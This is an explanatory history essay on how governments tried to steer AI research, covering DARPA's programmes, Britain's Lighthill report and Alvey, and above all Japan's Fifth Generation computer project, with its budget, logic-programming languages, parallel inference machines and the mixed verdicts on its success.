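# What past state-led AI megaprojects show about governments' ability to steer AI

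## What it means for a government to steer AI research

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the part of computer science that aims to make machines do things people use intelligence to do, such as understanding speech, reasoning or recognising objects. Governments have funded a great deal of AI research. The American field began with a 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College, funded by a $7,500 grant from a private foundation, but military money arrived within a few years. From the 1960s to the 1990s DARPA, the US Defense Department's agency for high-risk research, supplied most of the country's funding for AI research, according to *Funding a Revolution* (1999), the National Research Council's history of federal support for computing.

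In the 1980s several governments set out to do more than pay. Japan ran its Fifth Generation project from 1982 to 1993, and the United States ran Strategic Computing from 1983 to 1993. Britain's Alvey Programme began in 1983 and the European Community's ESPRIT in 1984. All four were attempts to steer research, that is, to influence what researchers do and what becomes of their work. A government can do this in five ways:

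- It can pay. Project MAC, a DARPA-funded computing project at MIT, put roughly a third of its $2.3 million annual budget into AI in the 1960s, with few specific objectives attached.
- It can choose the technical route. In the 1970s DARPA moved money out of robotics, which hurt laboratories that had committed themselves to robots.
- It can make the parts fit together. DARPA backed the work of Vinton Cerf and Robert Kahn on the common rules that let separate computer networks exchange data.
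- It can get results used. By the National Research Council's account, IBM made little use of a new processor design of its own because it might have cut into sales of existing machines. DARPA paid university groups to carry on with the idea, and other companies brought it to market.
- It can limit what anyone builds or releases. The Reagan administration used export controls in its high-technology policy, as Glickman notes in *AI and Tech Industrial Policy*.

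Limits on public spending don't stop private companies from building a technology. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 barred the Defense Department from funding basic research without a "direct and apparent" military use, but any company could still do that research with its own money.

A programme can fail at one form of steering, choosing what to build, and do very well at another, getting new technology into use, as MIT's Whirlwind project did. The US Navy paid for Whirlwind as a computer-driven flight simulator. It cost far more than planned and never produced a simulator, but it did produce a digital computer fast enough to respond to events as they happened. The Air Force took that computer over for SAGE, its warning system against Soviet bombers. SAGE was largely obsolete when it entered service, because missiles had become the greater threat, but it trained a generation of computer engineers.

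### AI and computing around 1980

The most admired AI programs of the time were expert systems, which draw conclusions from rules written with the help of human specialists. At Stanford, Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Bruce Buchanan began DENDRAL in 1965. It worked out the likely structure of a molecule from chemical measurements and took almost ten years to develop. Its successor, MYCIN (1972–1980), helped doctors diagnose blood infections. MYCIN's designers separated the medical rules from the inference engine, the part of the program that applies rules to facts. Others could therefore keep the engine and replace the medical rules with rules about another subject, and companies were soon selling engines without rules, called "shells". A group at Carnegie Mellon University built XCON, which worked out how to configure the computers that Digital Equipment Corporation sold.

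A toy example shows what the people behind these systems meant by "knowledge processing". Suppose a gardener supplies two rules:

1. If the leaves are yellow and the soil is wet, the roots are rotting.
2. If the roots are rotting and the pot has no drain hole, the plant needs a new pot.

A user enters three facts: yellow leaves, wet soil, no drain hole. The inference engine compares these facts with the conditions of each rule. Both conditions of rule 1 hold, so the program adds "the roots are rotting" to its facts. Rule 2, which needs a fact about the roots, now applies too, and the program concludes that the plant needs a new pot. It has made two inferences without doing any arithmetic. No one had to specify the order in which to use the rules, and the program can list the ones it used if the user asks for a reason.

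Logic programming turned this way of working into a general method. The programmer writes logical statements, and the computer derives answers from them. In Prolog, a language that researchers in Marseille and Edinburgh developed in the 1970s, the gardener's knowledge looks like this, with ":-" for "if" and a comma for "and":

```
new_pot :- roots_rotting, no_drain_hole.
roots_rotting :- leaves_yellow, soil_wet.
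leaves_yellow.
soil_wet.
no_drain_hole.
```

Prolog checks whether `new_pot` is true by working backwards. `new_pot` requires `roots_rotting` and `no_drain_hole`. `roots_rotting` in turn requires `leaves_yellow` and `soil_wet`, and Prolog finds both among the facts. Because the work consists of steps like these, engineers could rate a machine by how many it performed per second, a measure called logical inferences per second (LIPS).

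Five lines give the computer almost nothing to search through. But if ten rules might apply at every step, a chain of six steps can run in a million different ways, and a machine ten times as fast gets only one step further in the same time. In general, *b* choices over *d* steps give *b*ᵈ chains. Expert systems escaped the problem by using specialists' knowledge to cut down the choices, but this made them narrow. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, called them "brittle" because a small change in knowledge or practice could make one useless.

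McCarthy had also created Lisp, the language most American AI researchers used. Lisp stores both data and programs as lists, so a program can examine and rewrite other programs. It also has to manage the computer's memory automatically. By the early 1980s, LMI, Symbolics and Xerox were selling expensive computers designed for Lisp. Gaines's essay *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, from about 1984, described these Lisp machines as filling a small specialist niche.

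Chips were changing much faster. By Gaines's figures, the number of logic gates on a chip doubled every year from 1959 and every eighteen months from 1973, which implies about a 160-fold increase between 1973 and 1984. Smaller elements also ran faster, so designers could make chips more complex without making them slower. Carver Mead and Lynn Conway had worked out methods that let university groups design large chips, and new software could turn a description of what a chip should do into a layout for the factory. Gaines expected manufacturers to end up with more chips than professional users could absorb, which gave the industry a reason to want computers that anybody could talk to.

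Cheap processors also raised hopes for parallel computers, in which many processors work on one problem at once. Raj Reddy of Carnegie Mellon reported in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that a colleague had run a speech program on a multiprocessor machine faster than people talk, at least for several tasks. It was much less clear how far reasoning could be divided this way. In the gardener's example, two processors could check for yellow leaves and wet soil at the same time, but rule 2 has to wait for the result of rule 1 no matter how many processors are available.

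### The Lighthill report

By 1980 Britain's AI community had been weakened, and many histories trace this to a report by James Lighthill. In the early 1970s the Science Research Council, the main public funder of British university science, was receiving more and more applications for AI work. The Edinburgh group wanted an expensive American computer, and the council seems to have worried about costs, according to the Royal Society's *brain boxes* (2025). The council's head, Brian Flowers, asked Lighthill for an outsider's view. Lighthill was a Cambridge mathematician famous for his work on fluids, and he claimed no previous acquaintance with AI. His report was meant to help the council decide which requests to support, according to McCarthy's *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*.

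In the survey that opens the *Lighthill Report* (1973) by Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read print. Category C was the use of computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, the "bridge" between them, consisted of robots and programs that imitated general human abilities in toy settings such as a table top with coloured blocks. He credited A and C with respectable if disappointing progress, and doubted that there were good reasons for doing B at all. He thought the general cause of disappointment was that researchers had failed to account for the "combinatorial explosion", in which the number of possible combinations grows too quickly for faster machines to keep up. He observed that programs succeeded only when programmers had put in a great deal of detailed knowledge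 about the problem, with DENDRAL as his prime example. A few years later, enthusiasts for expert systems built an industry on the same observation.

The *Lighthill Report* led to what an overview printed with the archived copy calls a "massive loss of confidence" in AI among British academics and at the council itself, which lasted almost a decade. Work continued, but there was no other major effort until a review meeting in September 1982, whose findings went into the Alvey programme. The report also led the US Defense Department to set up a panel to assess DARPA's AI work, after which money moved out of robotics.

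How much of this was Lighthill's doing is open to dispute. The historian Jon Agar, in *What is science for?* (2020), went through Lighthill's papers and concluded that the council had steered this apparently independent report before he wrote it. If so, the report was partly a means of carrying out a decision that officials were already inclined to make. Lighthill maintained in 1982 that the reorganisation after his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish. Either way, a funder with a near-monopoly could redirect a small field by losing interest in it. The intervention was also cheap, since Agar found that Lighthill charged a total of £491.40 for thirty-nine days' work.

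### DARPA's speech programme

Lighthill also wrote that large sums spent on getting machines to recognise ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted". DARPA had just begun to spend more on the same problem. In 1971 Lawrence Roberts, the director of the agency's computing office, started a speech-understanding programme against the advice of a National Academy of Sciences committee. He wanted a system that could handle 10,000 English words spoken by anyone. His advisers cut this to 1,000 words, spoken in a quiet room by a limited number of people on a restricted subject. Roberts committed $3 million a year for five years and planned to continue the programme for five more.

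DARPA set an unusually precise target. The system had to get the meaning wrong less than 10% of the time and stay within a computing limit. DARPA did not prescribe a method, and several groups built competing systems. The best was Carnegie Mellon's Harpy, which stored every sentence its task allowed as a path through a single network of sounds. As it processed speech, it kept only the best path and close alternatives to avoid a combinatorial explosion. In 1976, Harpy handled a vocabulary of 1,011 words, got the meaning wrong 5% of the time, and ran about ten times faster than the target required.

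Reddy, whose group built the system, called the effort one of the few five-year predictions in AI that came true "on time and within budget". Some of DARPA's own managers thought the programme had failed, and the agency ended it without the planned second phase. Both views were defensible because nobody had settled at the start exactly how to test the systems. By Reddy's figures, Hearsay-II, Carnegie Mellon's other final entry, got the meaning wrong 16% of the time with a simple grammar and 26% with a more complex one. A target of "1,000 words" is therefore of little use without a rule for how freely the speaker may combine them. When DARPA returned to speech in 1984, its managers and the researchers agreed on the tests beforehand.

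The most valuable result came from Dragon, a system that did not win, which James Baker built as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon. Dragon used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states, each with some probability of leading to the next and of producing a given sound. It got 51% of sentences wrong, compared with 69% for its predecessor, but was five to ten times slower. Harpy used Dragon's network but left out the probabilities. Baker and his wife Janet went to IBM and later founded a company, and in 1997 they released a dictation program for personal computers that used the probabilistic approach and had a vocabulary of 23,000 words.

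### Why a research programme is hard to judge

Whether the $15 million was well spent depends on what would have happened without it. Economists call the results that a programme adds beyond this its additionality. It can't be measured directly here, because there is no comparable United States in which DARPA never funded speech research. The available evidence is mixed. The Bakers moved to Carnegie Mellon, one of DARPA's main contractors, because their previous university had neither speech experts nor enough computing power. But Bell Laboratories had worked on speech since the 1950s, IBM carried on after DARPA stopped, and some scholars trace the use of hidden Markov models to engineers and statisticians outside AI. The programme probably brought the result forward, but nobody can say by how many years.

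Goals also change during a project. DARPA built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet, so that researchers could share computers at distant sites. It did that, but it became important mainly for email and other unplanned uses. An evaluator who considered only the original aim would have recorded a modest success and missed most of the network's importance.

The benefits of research can also take decades to appear. Hidden Markov models took about twenty years to reach general-purpose speech products for personal computers, which first needed faster processors and more memory. An assessment in 1980 would have found a cancelled programme and no product. The benefits eventually went to private firms that had also spent heavily, long after the original programme's accounts had been closed.

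The National Research Council concluded that quantifying the benefits of federal research is "difficult, if not impossible", and argued from selected cases instead. Most of these cases are technologies that became widely used, such as the Internet and relational databases, so they show that public funding can matter a great deal but not how often similar funding produced nothing. The council also points out that failed projects teach useful lessons. That is true of Whirlwind, but a defender could say it of any project, so it is of little use for comparing programmes. Targets set in advance are a better guide, provided that the test for meeting them is also set in advance.

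Even veterans of the Strategic Computing programme disagreed about its goals, methods and achievements, so their accounts do not settle the matter either. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) describes these disagreements. DARPA commissioned the book in the 1990s, but a new office director then decided to withdraw the agency's support. He reasoned that a favourable history would look like a whitewash and that DARPA's enemies would use an unfavourable one against it.

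## Japan's Fifth Generation project

In the 1970s, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) used national computer projects to help Japanese firms catch up with foreign competitors. By the end of the decade the firms had largely caught up, at least in hardware, so MITI needed a new purpose for such projects. It chose to pursue research on a kind of computer that nobody had built. The research ran from 1982 to 1993, followed by two more years of work to make the software run on ordinary machines.

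### From catching up to original research

MITI asked the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a body that promoted computing, to investigate a computer that would break with existing designs. JIPDEC set up a committee of about a hundred specialists from universities, industry and government laboratories, which met well over a hundred times between 1979 and 1981. The committee considered computers that reason with knowledge, machines for very large databases, powerful workstations, systems that divide functions among several computers, and supercomputers for science. It made reasoning with knowledge the core of the project. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993) condenses an account of these years by Koichi Furukawa, a deputy director of the project's research centre.

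The name came from counting computer generations by their components: vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits, and then chips with very large numbers of elements. The fifth generation would also differ in its design. Almost all computers followed the design associated with the mathematician John von Neumann, in which one processor carries out instructions one at a time. The committee wanted a prototype with 1,000 processors working at the same time and performing between 100 million and 1 billion logical inferences per second (LIPS). The designers of the project's first workstation aimed for 20,000 to 30,000 LIPS, so even the prototype's lower target was more than 3,000 times as fast.

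Japan pursued the Fifth Generation project partly for prestige. The Israeli computer scientist Ehud Shapiro reported on its aims in 1982, before anyone knew how the machines would turn out. His report, quoted in Shapiro (1992), said the Japanese wanted to refute the accusation that they only exploited imported knowledge, and planned to give their results to researchers everywhere. It also described a more practical aim of developing complete systems suitable for the major computer applications of the next decade.

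The committee presented its ideas at a conference in Tokyo in October 1981, and press reports of it caused alarm abroad. Kazuhiro Fuchi, who directed the research, said in a 1992 speech (printed in Yamamoto and Barron, 1992, *Scientific Information Bulletin*) that the conference had discussed many "dreams and concepts" and that the plans were much more modest by the time work began. Fuchi and his colleagues had dropped a machine-translation system from the goals because they thought a highly intelligent one was impossible in ten years and companies were already developing simpler ones. They also dropped most of the pattern-recognition work, which had been the subject of an earlier ten-year MITI project. The remaining goal was "parallel inference", meaning reasoning by many processors at once.

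### The budget and the billion-dollar myth

MITI planned three stages over ten years and later added a year for evaluation and improvements.

| Stage | Fiscal years | Purpose | Budget (billion yen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 1982–1984 | Basic technologies | about 8 |
| Intermediate | 1985–1988 | Small and medium-sized subsystems | about 22 |
| Final | 1989–1991 | Complete prototype | about 21 |
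| Extra year | 1992 | Evaluation and improvement | 3.6 |

These are Furukawa's figures as Kahaner reported them, and they total about 54 billion yen, all from MITI. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives 54.15 billion yen, and the IPSJ Computer Museum, run by Japan's Information Processing Society, also puts the total at about 54 billion.

Sources agree much less about the sum in dollars, mainly because the yen roughly doubled in value during the project. The 54 billion yen was worth about $216 million at the 1982 rate of about 250 yen to the dollar, and $432 million at the 1992 rate of about 125. Ishikawa converted the whole sum at 130 yen to the dollar and got $416.54 million. *Fifth Generation Computer*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, gives just under 57 billion yen for the years to 1994, or about $320 million.

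The larger dollar totals often quoted for the project don't match any exchange rate from those years. An anonymous web article titled *The Billion-Dollar Gamble That Spooked the West* calls it a "billion-dollar initiative", which would require a rate of 54 yen to the dollar, and the yen has never been that strong. Another common figure is $850 million. These totals may include expected contributions from industry, since MITI founded the project's institute jointly with private firms, but Furukawa's accounts show only MITI's money. The *Fifth Generation Computer* article instead understates spending, giving 7.2 million yen for the most expensive year, which must be a slip for 7.2 billion. It also puts the project's annual spending at less than 1% of what the electronics and communications equipment industry spent on research and development, so the project was small compared with the industry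 it was meant to influence, though large for a single line of computer research.

### An institute of borrowed engineers

The Institute for New Generation Computer Technology (ICOT) opened in Tokyo in 1982 to run the project. It started with about 40 researchers, according to Michard (1992). David Kahaner, an American mathematician who followed Japanese computing for the US Office of Naval Research, counted about 100 in 1992, almost all of them under 35. Most were engineers on loan from computer manufacturers for three or four years. Almost 200 Japanese researchers had worked at ICOT by then, according to Kahaner's assessment, which Yamamoto and Barron published with Fuchi's speech.

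ICOT brought together engineers from rival Japanese firms, who did not normally share an office. Evan Tick, an American who worked there for a year, thought this mixing was one of the project's less visible successes. In *ICOT Evaluation Report*, Tick (1992) described working groups that included university professors, email that connected the engineers to colleagues abroad, and an unusually high number of doctorates. Several engineers moved to competitors or universities instead of returning to the companies that had lent them. Large Japanese firms still expected people to stay for life, and Tick thought these moves surprised some of the companies.

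The project was supposed to serve researchers worldwide, but few from outside Japan took part. There were about 75, from 12 countries, and only seven of them worked at ICOT for a year or more.

MITI had no guaranteed ten-year budget and had to negotiate with the Ministry of Finance every year. According to ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project*, researchers planned each stage in detail only at the end of the previous one, and funding was to depend on what they had achieved. This in principle gave the government regular chances to change course, but the project kept its central approach while extending its timetable and reducing its goals.

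Fuchi was largely responsible for that constancy. In his 1992 speech, he joked that the planning committee's enthusiasm had given the project some "extra humps", like the camel that results when a committee designs a horse. He had pushed for parallel inference instead, and said he could have been dismissed at any time if his opinions had been unacceptable. Fuchi saw research as testing a hypothesis, which had to be as pure as possible for the result to mean anything. He therefore wanted the hardware, operating system and applications all built around one language. Some of his researchers resisted at first. The policy made the parts fit together unusually well, but a mistake about the language or the hardware would affect everything else.

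### Why logic programming, and why not Prolog

The planners chose logic programming to link two aims that were not obviously related: programs that reason with knowledge, and computers with many processors. A program in an ordinary language is a sequence of instructions, so running it on many processors requires working out which instructions can safely be carried out at the same time. The statements of a logic program leave much of the order open, so several processors can check independent conditions at once, such as the gardener's yellow leaves and wet soil. If the hardware could execute such statements directly, the people writing down knowledge and the engineers designing processors could use the same language.

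ICOT began with Prolog. Its engineers extended the language, built a workstation to run it and wrote the workstation's operating system in it. They then ran into Prolog's lack of concurrency, which Furukawa called a "serious problem". The language could not describe activities that run side by side, exchange results and wait for one another.

Prolog is difficult to run on many processors at once because of how it searches. When several rules might apply, it tries the first, and if that fails, it undoes its work and tries the next. This is convenient on one processor, but with a hundred, many others may already be using a result when one processor withdraws it, and they would then have to undo their own work too.

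Researchers abroad had started to deal with this. Keith Clark and Steve Gregory had designed the Relational Language, and Shapiro had designed Concurrent Prolog. Both used "committed choice": the program tests the conditions of its rules, picks one rule whose conditions hold, and never goes back on that choice. Kazunori Ueda of ICOT simplified the idea in a language called Guarded Horn Clauses (GHC). A vertical bar in each GHC rule separates the conditions, or "guard", from the action:

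```
repot(Leaves, Soil, Answer) :- Leaves = yellow, Soil = wet | Answer = yes.
repot(Leaves, Soil, Answer) :- Leaves = green | Answer = no.
```

Suppose one processor is examining the leaves and another is measuring the soil. If neither has finished, the program cannot pass either guard, so it waits. If the leaves are green, it commits to the second rule and answers "no" without waiting for the soil measurement. If they are yellow, it also waits for the soil measurement. The programmer never has to write an instruction to wait, because each rule waits automatically until the data for its conditions arrive. Chikayama and Fujise (1998) credit this mechanism, and the fact that a variable can receive a value only once, with making parallel programs far easier to write than in ordinary languages.

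Takashi Chikayama turned GHC into a practical language, KL1 (for "kernel language"). From the middle of the project onwards, the hardware teams built machines to run KL1 and the software teams wrote programs in it. Programmers could change which processor ran each part of a program without changing the program's meaning. Furukawa considered GHC the project's most important achievement.

Committed choice removed automatic search, which was a large part of what made Prolog attractive for reasoning. Chikayama (1994), in *Parallel Basic Software*, acknowledged that this put KL1 at a lower level than Prolog, further from what people who wrote reasoning programs needed. ICOT supplied the missing search with MGTP, a theorem prover that ran on top of KL1. KL1 still served as the "bridge" between knowledge and parallel hardware, but it ended up closer to the hardware than the planners had intended.

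### What the machines achieved

ICOT built single-processor machines first, so that its programmers would have something to work on. These were the Personal Sequential Inference machines, or PSI. Van Roy (1993), in a history of Prolog systems, recorded their progress:

| Machine | First working | Clock speed | Number shipped | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI-I | December 1983 | 5 MHz | over 100 | |
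| PSI-II | December 1986 | 5, later 6.45 MHz | over 500 | 3–4 times PSI-I |
| PSI-III | late 1990 | 15 MHz | over 200 | 2–3 times PSI-II |

Mitsubishi sold PSI machines commercially in Japan, although most of the PSI-IIs went to ICOT. The PSI-I's main attraction, rather than its speed, was its 80 megabytes of memory, which was huge for the time. ICOT later connected PSI-II processors to form the Multi-PSI, a parallel computer on which ICOT's programmers spent years learning to use KL1.

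The final prototypes were the Parallel Inference Machines (PIM). ICOT had five models built to compare designs. *Outline of 5 modules of PIM*, a page in ICOT's archive, lists maximum sizes of 512, 256, 256, 16 and 16 processors, which add up to 1,056. The committee had asked for a system of a thousand processors. ICOT reached that number only by counting all five machines together, which it described as "about 1,000 processors in total".

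ICOT met the lower end of its speed target of 100 million to 1 billion LIPS. *Parallel Inference System*, a guide to ICOT's 1992 demonstrations, gives 300,000 to 600,000 steps per second for each processor of the two main models, and about 250 million for the full 512-processor machine. The 256-processor model had a peak speed of 128 million LIPS. Stickel (1992), in *Report on ICOT*, accepted that the project had achieved its goal of 100 million LIPS. ICOT did not reach the upper end, but Furukawa expected a parallel machine the size of a large cabinet to do so by about 2000.

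ICOT's speed figures were generous. They come from "append", a very short program that joins two lists, and the figure for the full machine is close to the speed of one processor multiplied by 512. Real programs lose time when processors wait for data or run out of work. In June 1992, Kahaner doubted that a real application would reach or sustain 100 million inferences per second. ICOT's results for applications were more informative. Applications ran between several dozen and several hundred times as fast as on a single processor. In a few cases the gain was nearly proportional to the number of processors, which was impressive for problems as irregular as reasoning.

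The project's software was at least as notable as its hardware. PIMOS, the operating system of the parallel machines, contained about 133,000 lines of KL1, a logic programming language. Many computer scientists had doubted that an operating system could be written in such a language. At the final conference, ICOT also demonstrated programs, mostly small prototypes, that laid out circuits, compared protein sequences and reasoned about legal cases. Kahaner thought ICOT might have done better to organize the work around a few big applications. Shapiro similarly objected that ICOT's own staff had developed the applications in an "artificial setup", when people who needed such programs should have done so. This is the usual weakness of technology push, in which developers choose what to build based on research results.

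### How ordinary processors overtook special ones

In February 1991 Aquarius, a Prolog system that Van Roy helped develop at the University of California, Berkeley, reached 1.1 million LIPS on an ordinary workstation, the SPARCstation 1+. This was about two to four times the speed of one PIM processor, and the workstation was on sale more than a year before ICOT showed its finished machines. The comparison is not exact, because a PIM processor ran a different language and had to be able to work in parallel with hundreds of others. Still, only about ninety such workstations would have matched ICOT's target of 100 million LIPS, if anyone could have connected them without losing speed.

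Special hardware did make machines faster. Engineers at the European Computer-Industry Research Centre in Munich found that the Prolog features in their own machine, the KCM, made it 1.6 times as fast. A Berkeley chip gained a factor of 1.7 from features that took up about a tenth of its active area. But by Furukawa's figures, the speed of a single ICOT processor quadrupled every three years, or doubled every eighteen months. At that rate, a processor would become 1.7 times as fast in about fourteen months. ICOT's PSI models came out three and four years apart, so general-purpose chips improving at the same pace would have passed each model long before its successor was ready.

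Better compilers, the programs that translate a language into a processor's instructions, further reduced the advantage of special hardware. A compiler called Parma made Prolog programs run somewhat faster on a standard MIPS processor than they did on the special Berkeley chip at the same clock speed, because it analysed the programs more thoroughly before they ran.

ICOT later ran a similar test on its own hardware. After the main project ended, Chikayama's team wrote KLIC, a version of KL1 for ordinary computers that translates programs into C. They then ran its single-processor part on the largest PIM model. On average it was about as fast as the original KL1 system, even though it used none of the hardware's special features. Chikayama called this "unexpected". He noted that the original system had extra overhead because it had to be ready for parallel work, and used twice as much memory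 for each pointer. KLIC also did much worse when a program often had to stop and wait for data. Even so, the result meant that much of the special circuitry gave no clear benefit in ordinary sequential work.

The PIMs had dedicated networks for communication between processors, while KLIC relied on general-purpose message-passing software. *The Evaluation of Parallel Inference Machines* (Kumon and Hatazawa, 1994) found that KLIC's speed across several machines depended entirely on that software. The project might have kept most of the PIMs' advantage at a lower cost by buying standard processors and focusing its hardware work on connecting them.

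Stickel explained that the makers of a specialised processor have to recover its development costs from a small market, while the makers of a mass-market processor earn enough to keep improving it, even at tasks it does not suit. The same thing was happening to Lisp machines in the United States. The German logician Wolfgang Bibel (1992) conceded in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project* that general-purpose machines might become faster while engineers were still finishing a special one, but he was convinced that machines dedicated to a style of programming would ultimately win. This did not happen for logic programming. In March 1995, Van Roy (1995) wrote that the design of Prolog hardware had "died down since 1990".

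The decision to build special machines was easier to defend in 1982, when there were no fast, cheap workstations to buy and ICOT's programmers needed something to work on. The case was weaker by 1989, when the final stage began. The yearly budget talks and the review between stages should have prompted ICOT to reconsider, but it went ahead with five new models.

### Free software without a machine to run it

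ICOT's hardware decision also limited the use of its software. In 1992 MITI announced that it would release more than 70 large programs for free, with source code and no restrictions on changing or copying them. But much of the software needed a PSI, a Multi-PSI or a PIM, machines that hardly anyone outside Japan had. A simulator for ordinary computers was good enough for learning KL1 but not for running the large programs.

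MITI therefore paid for a two-year follow-on project, from April 1993 to March 1995. Chikayama acknowledged the problems it had to fix. The machines had many experimental features, and their designers had paid too little attention to cost. KL1 was the only high-level language available, so users couldn't reuse programs written in other languages. The operating system was also unfamiliar to new users. KLIC addressed these problems by running on Unix, which most researchers had, and by letting programmers mix KL1 with C. On standard tests, it ran about twice as fast as SICStus Prolog, one of the most popular Prolog systems of the time.

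By then there was little demand for KLIC. An organisation called AITEC maintained it after ICOT closed and held programming contests to attract users, but reported in one newsletter that there were fewer entrants than the year before, which it attributed to the difficulty of the tasks. The two largest PIM models went to the National Science Museum in Tokyo.

### Weighing the verdicts

In June 1992 ICOT invited foreign scientists to evaluate the project, and most of them praised it highly. One evaluator credited it in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report* with more impact than any other research project in computer science, and predicted a "runaway success" for a Japanese manufacturer that combined ICOT's software with Unix. Bibel called the project an "outstanding success".

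These evaluators were not neutral. Bibel said that he had shared Fuchi's vision since 1979 and that readers might consider his judgement biased. Shapiro's language was a forerunner of GHC, and Tick and Philip Treleaven, a British computer scientist, had both worked at ICOT. Shapiro described the evaluation workshop as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" against the two MITI officials present, in which members of a "Logic Programming Mafia" stood up one after another to demand that ICOT be extended. He then suggested that ICOT fund about 50 research grants around the world, at a total of 500 million yen a year.

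Because these witnesses were friendly to the project, their admissions are more telling than their praise. Shapiro wrote that ICOT had shown its approach to be practical but had not shown its "conclusive superiority", which he and others had hoped to see within ten years. Some speakers at the workshop thought that investing so much in hardware had been a mistake. Bibel put the economic impact at "probably close to zero", though he expected it to become enormous in the long run. He also claimed that logic programming had made software production faster by orders of magnitude, based on comparing the amount of KL1 code ICOT had written in about two and a half years with his general experience of other projects. Without a trial in which similar teams wrote the same programs in different languages, it's hard to know how much of this was due to the language and how much to a hundred talented young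 engineers.

Kahaner had less at stake. When he asked officials at the Japanese manufacturers how the project had affected them, they consistently gave a polite "not much". Their companies had built the hardware and lent the engineers, so they were in a good position to know. Fuchi had already estimated in his speech that the results would need another five years to mature, but the applications he expected did not appear in that time.

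Newspapers have usually been harsher. The Asia Business Daily's *1980s Japan 5th Generation Computer Project* called the project a "disastrous failure" that squandered $400 million. It also said the government withdrew all its support in 1992, although the follow-on project began after that. Part of this judgement rests on goals that ICOT never adopted. Fuchi complained that people accused him of failing to solve the hardest problems in AI, or to build a machine that translated as well as a human, and Kahaner agreed that the "impossibly high expectations" were Western. But the organisers were partly responsible for these expectations. According to Bibel, the first report on the project included a grand vision of knowledge engineering "for political reasons", and the public mistook it for the target. Fuchi said that ambitious talk had been valuable in 1981, when most people thought AI research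 would have no practical use.

In *Japan's technology policy* (1996), Yoshiaki Nakamura and Minoru Shibuya offered the fullest defence of the project. They argued that it never aimed to make Japanese industry more competitive, so it should not be criticised for a lack of commercial products. In their view, its primary objective was basic research for the benefit of the international community, and it fulfilled this. The planning documents and Shapiro's notes from 1982 support them on the aim of original research. But the notes also show that the project's leaders intended to build systems for the main applications of the 1990s, which ICOT did not do. The defence also doesn't explain why researchers, the intended beneficiaries, made so little use of the results. Researchers didn't need a commercial product, but they did need software that ran on their own computers, and they got an efficient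 version only after the main project ended.

Nakamura and Shibuya also credited the project with moving the research it started away from government money, which seems too strong. AITEC later reported that former ICOT researchers had won support from new government research programmes, which paid around 100 to 300 million yen each.

The project's best-supported benefit is that it trained people. Kahaner found in 1992 that Japanese companies probably had as much expertise in symbolic computing and parallel machines as any in the West, and that Japanese research on theorem proving had become comparable to Western work, which was far from true ten years earlier. MEXT's *How AI Will Transform Science, Technology and Innovation* (2024), a white paper from Japan's education and science ministry, similarly concludes that the project helped train many people in universities and companies, but that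 the limits of practical application became clear and the AI boom ended.

Here too, it is hard to tell what would have happened without the project. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, believed that the launch pushed Japanese companies to move major resources into software, and that their software industry overtook Europe's during the 1980s as a result. But the same firms were growing fast in a booming economy and might have hired and trained many of these engineers anyway. Tick admired the training but thought that larger changes in Japan were also loosening the old career patterns, and he wondered whether building such networks required a national project of this size. He would have preferred a permanent institute of computer science, open to visitors and company trainees, without the pressure to deliver an advanced machine by a fixed date.

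MITI chose another ten-year project, called Real World Computing. Treleaven read its planning documents and wrote that replacing every reference to logic in the Fifth Generation plan with neural networks would make the two plans almost identical. Neural networks are programs that learn from examples instead of following written rules, and Treleaven thought they had still been "a good seven years away" when MITI settled on logic. He meant the comparison as praise. He considered the planning the most valuable part of the project because MITI had gathered the leading experts, built a consensus about the future and distributed it to industry.

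## How Western experts and governments judged the Japanese challenge

Edward Feigenbaum, one of the Stanford scientists behind DENDRAL, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck published *The Fifth Generation: Artificial Intelligence and Japan's Computer Challenge to the World* in 1983, when ICOT was about a year old. They warned that ICOT's work could make Japan the world's dominant industrial power. Such warnings helped win money for new programmes in the United States and Europe. Many of the book's forecasts gave or implied a date, so they can be checked.

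### Forecasts and outcomes

Feigenbaum and McCorduck thought that knowledge was replacing land, labour and capital as the main source of wealth. Japan had few natural resources, so they thought it had to build a "knowledge industry", as the historian Colin Garvey recounts in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* (2018). In *The fifth generation* (1984), an adaptation of their book for the magazine *Creative Computing*, they compared AI with the car in 1890. Inventors had already built working machines by hand, and Japan now planned to mass-produce them, as Henry Ford had done with cars.

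Reviewers of the book reported other predictions. *The great race* (1983), in the *Christian Science Monitor*, described one about America's lead in the technology. In *The Fifth Generation*, a review for the *Dallas Morning News*, the consultant Steven Schlossstein (1983) described another about spin-offs. John McCarthy's (1984) review for the magazine *Reason*, also titled *The Fifth Generation*, summarized the book's predictions for "knowledge engineering", the craft of building expert systems.

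| Forecast | Reported by | Outcome by the mid-1990s |
|---|---|---|
| Japan gains an "unequivocal advantage" over the rest of the world, perhaps by the mid-1990s | Feigenbaum and McCorduck | Wrong. Japan's boom had ended, and the project had given its firms no visible lead. |
| Even partial success gives Japan "distant leadership" of the world's information business | Feigenbaum and McCorduck | Wrong. The project partly succeeded, and no such lead followed. |
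| The new computers converse, learn, and understand speech and pictures | Feigenbaum and McCorduck | Wrong. ICOT dropped most of the work on speech and pictures early on. |
| Intelligent machines become a mass-market product | Feigenbaum and McCorduck | Wrong. Shipments of ICOT's PSI workstations came to a little over 800. |
| Professionals and clerks become more productive "by orders of magnitude" | Feigenbaum and McCorduck | Wrong. ICOT's applications were mostly small prototypes. |
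| Knowledge engineering dominates computing by the 1990s | McCarthy | Wrong. Expert systems remained a specialised product. |
| America's lead of two to three years is running out | The Christian Science Monitor | Partly right. Japan caught up in skills but not in products. |
| The spin-offs are enormous even if the project fails | Schlossstein | Mostly wrong. The project trained many people but produced little that companies used. |

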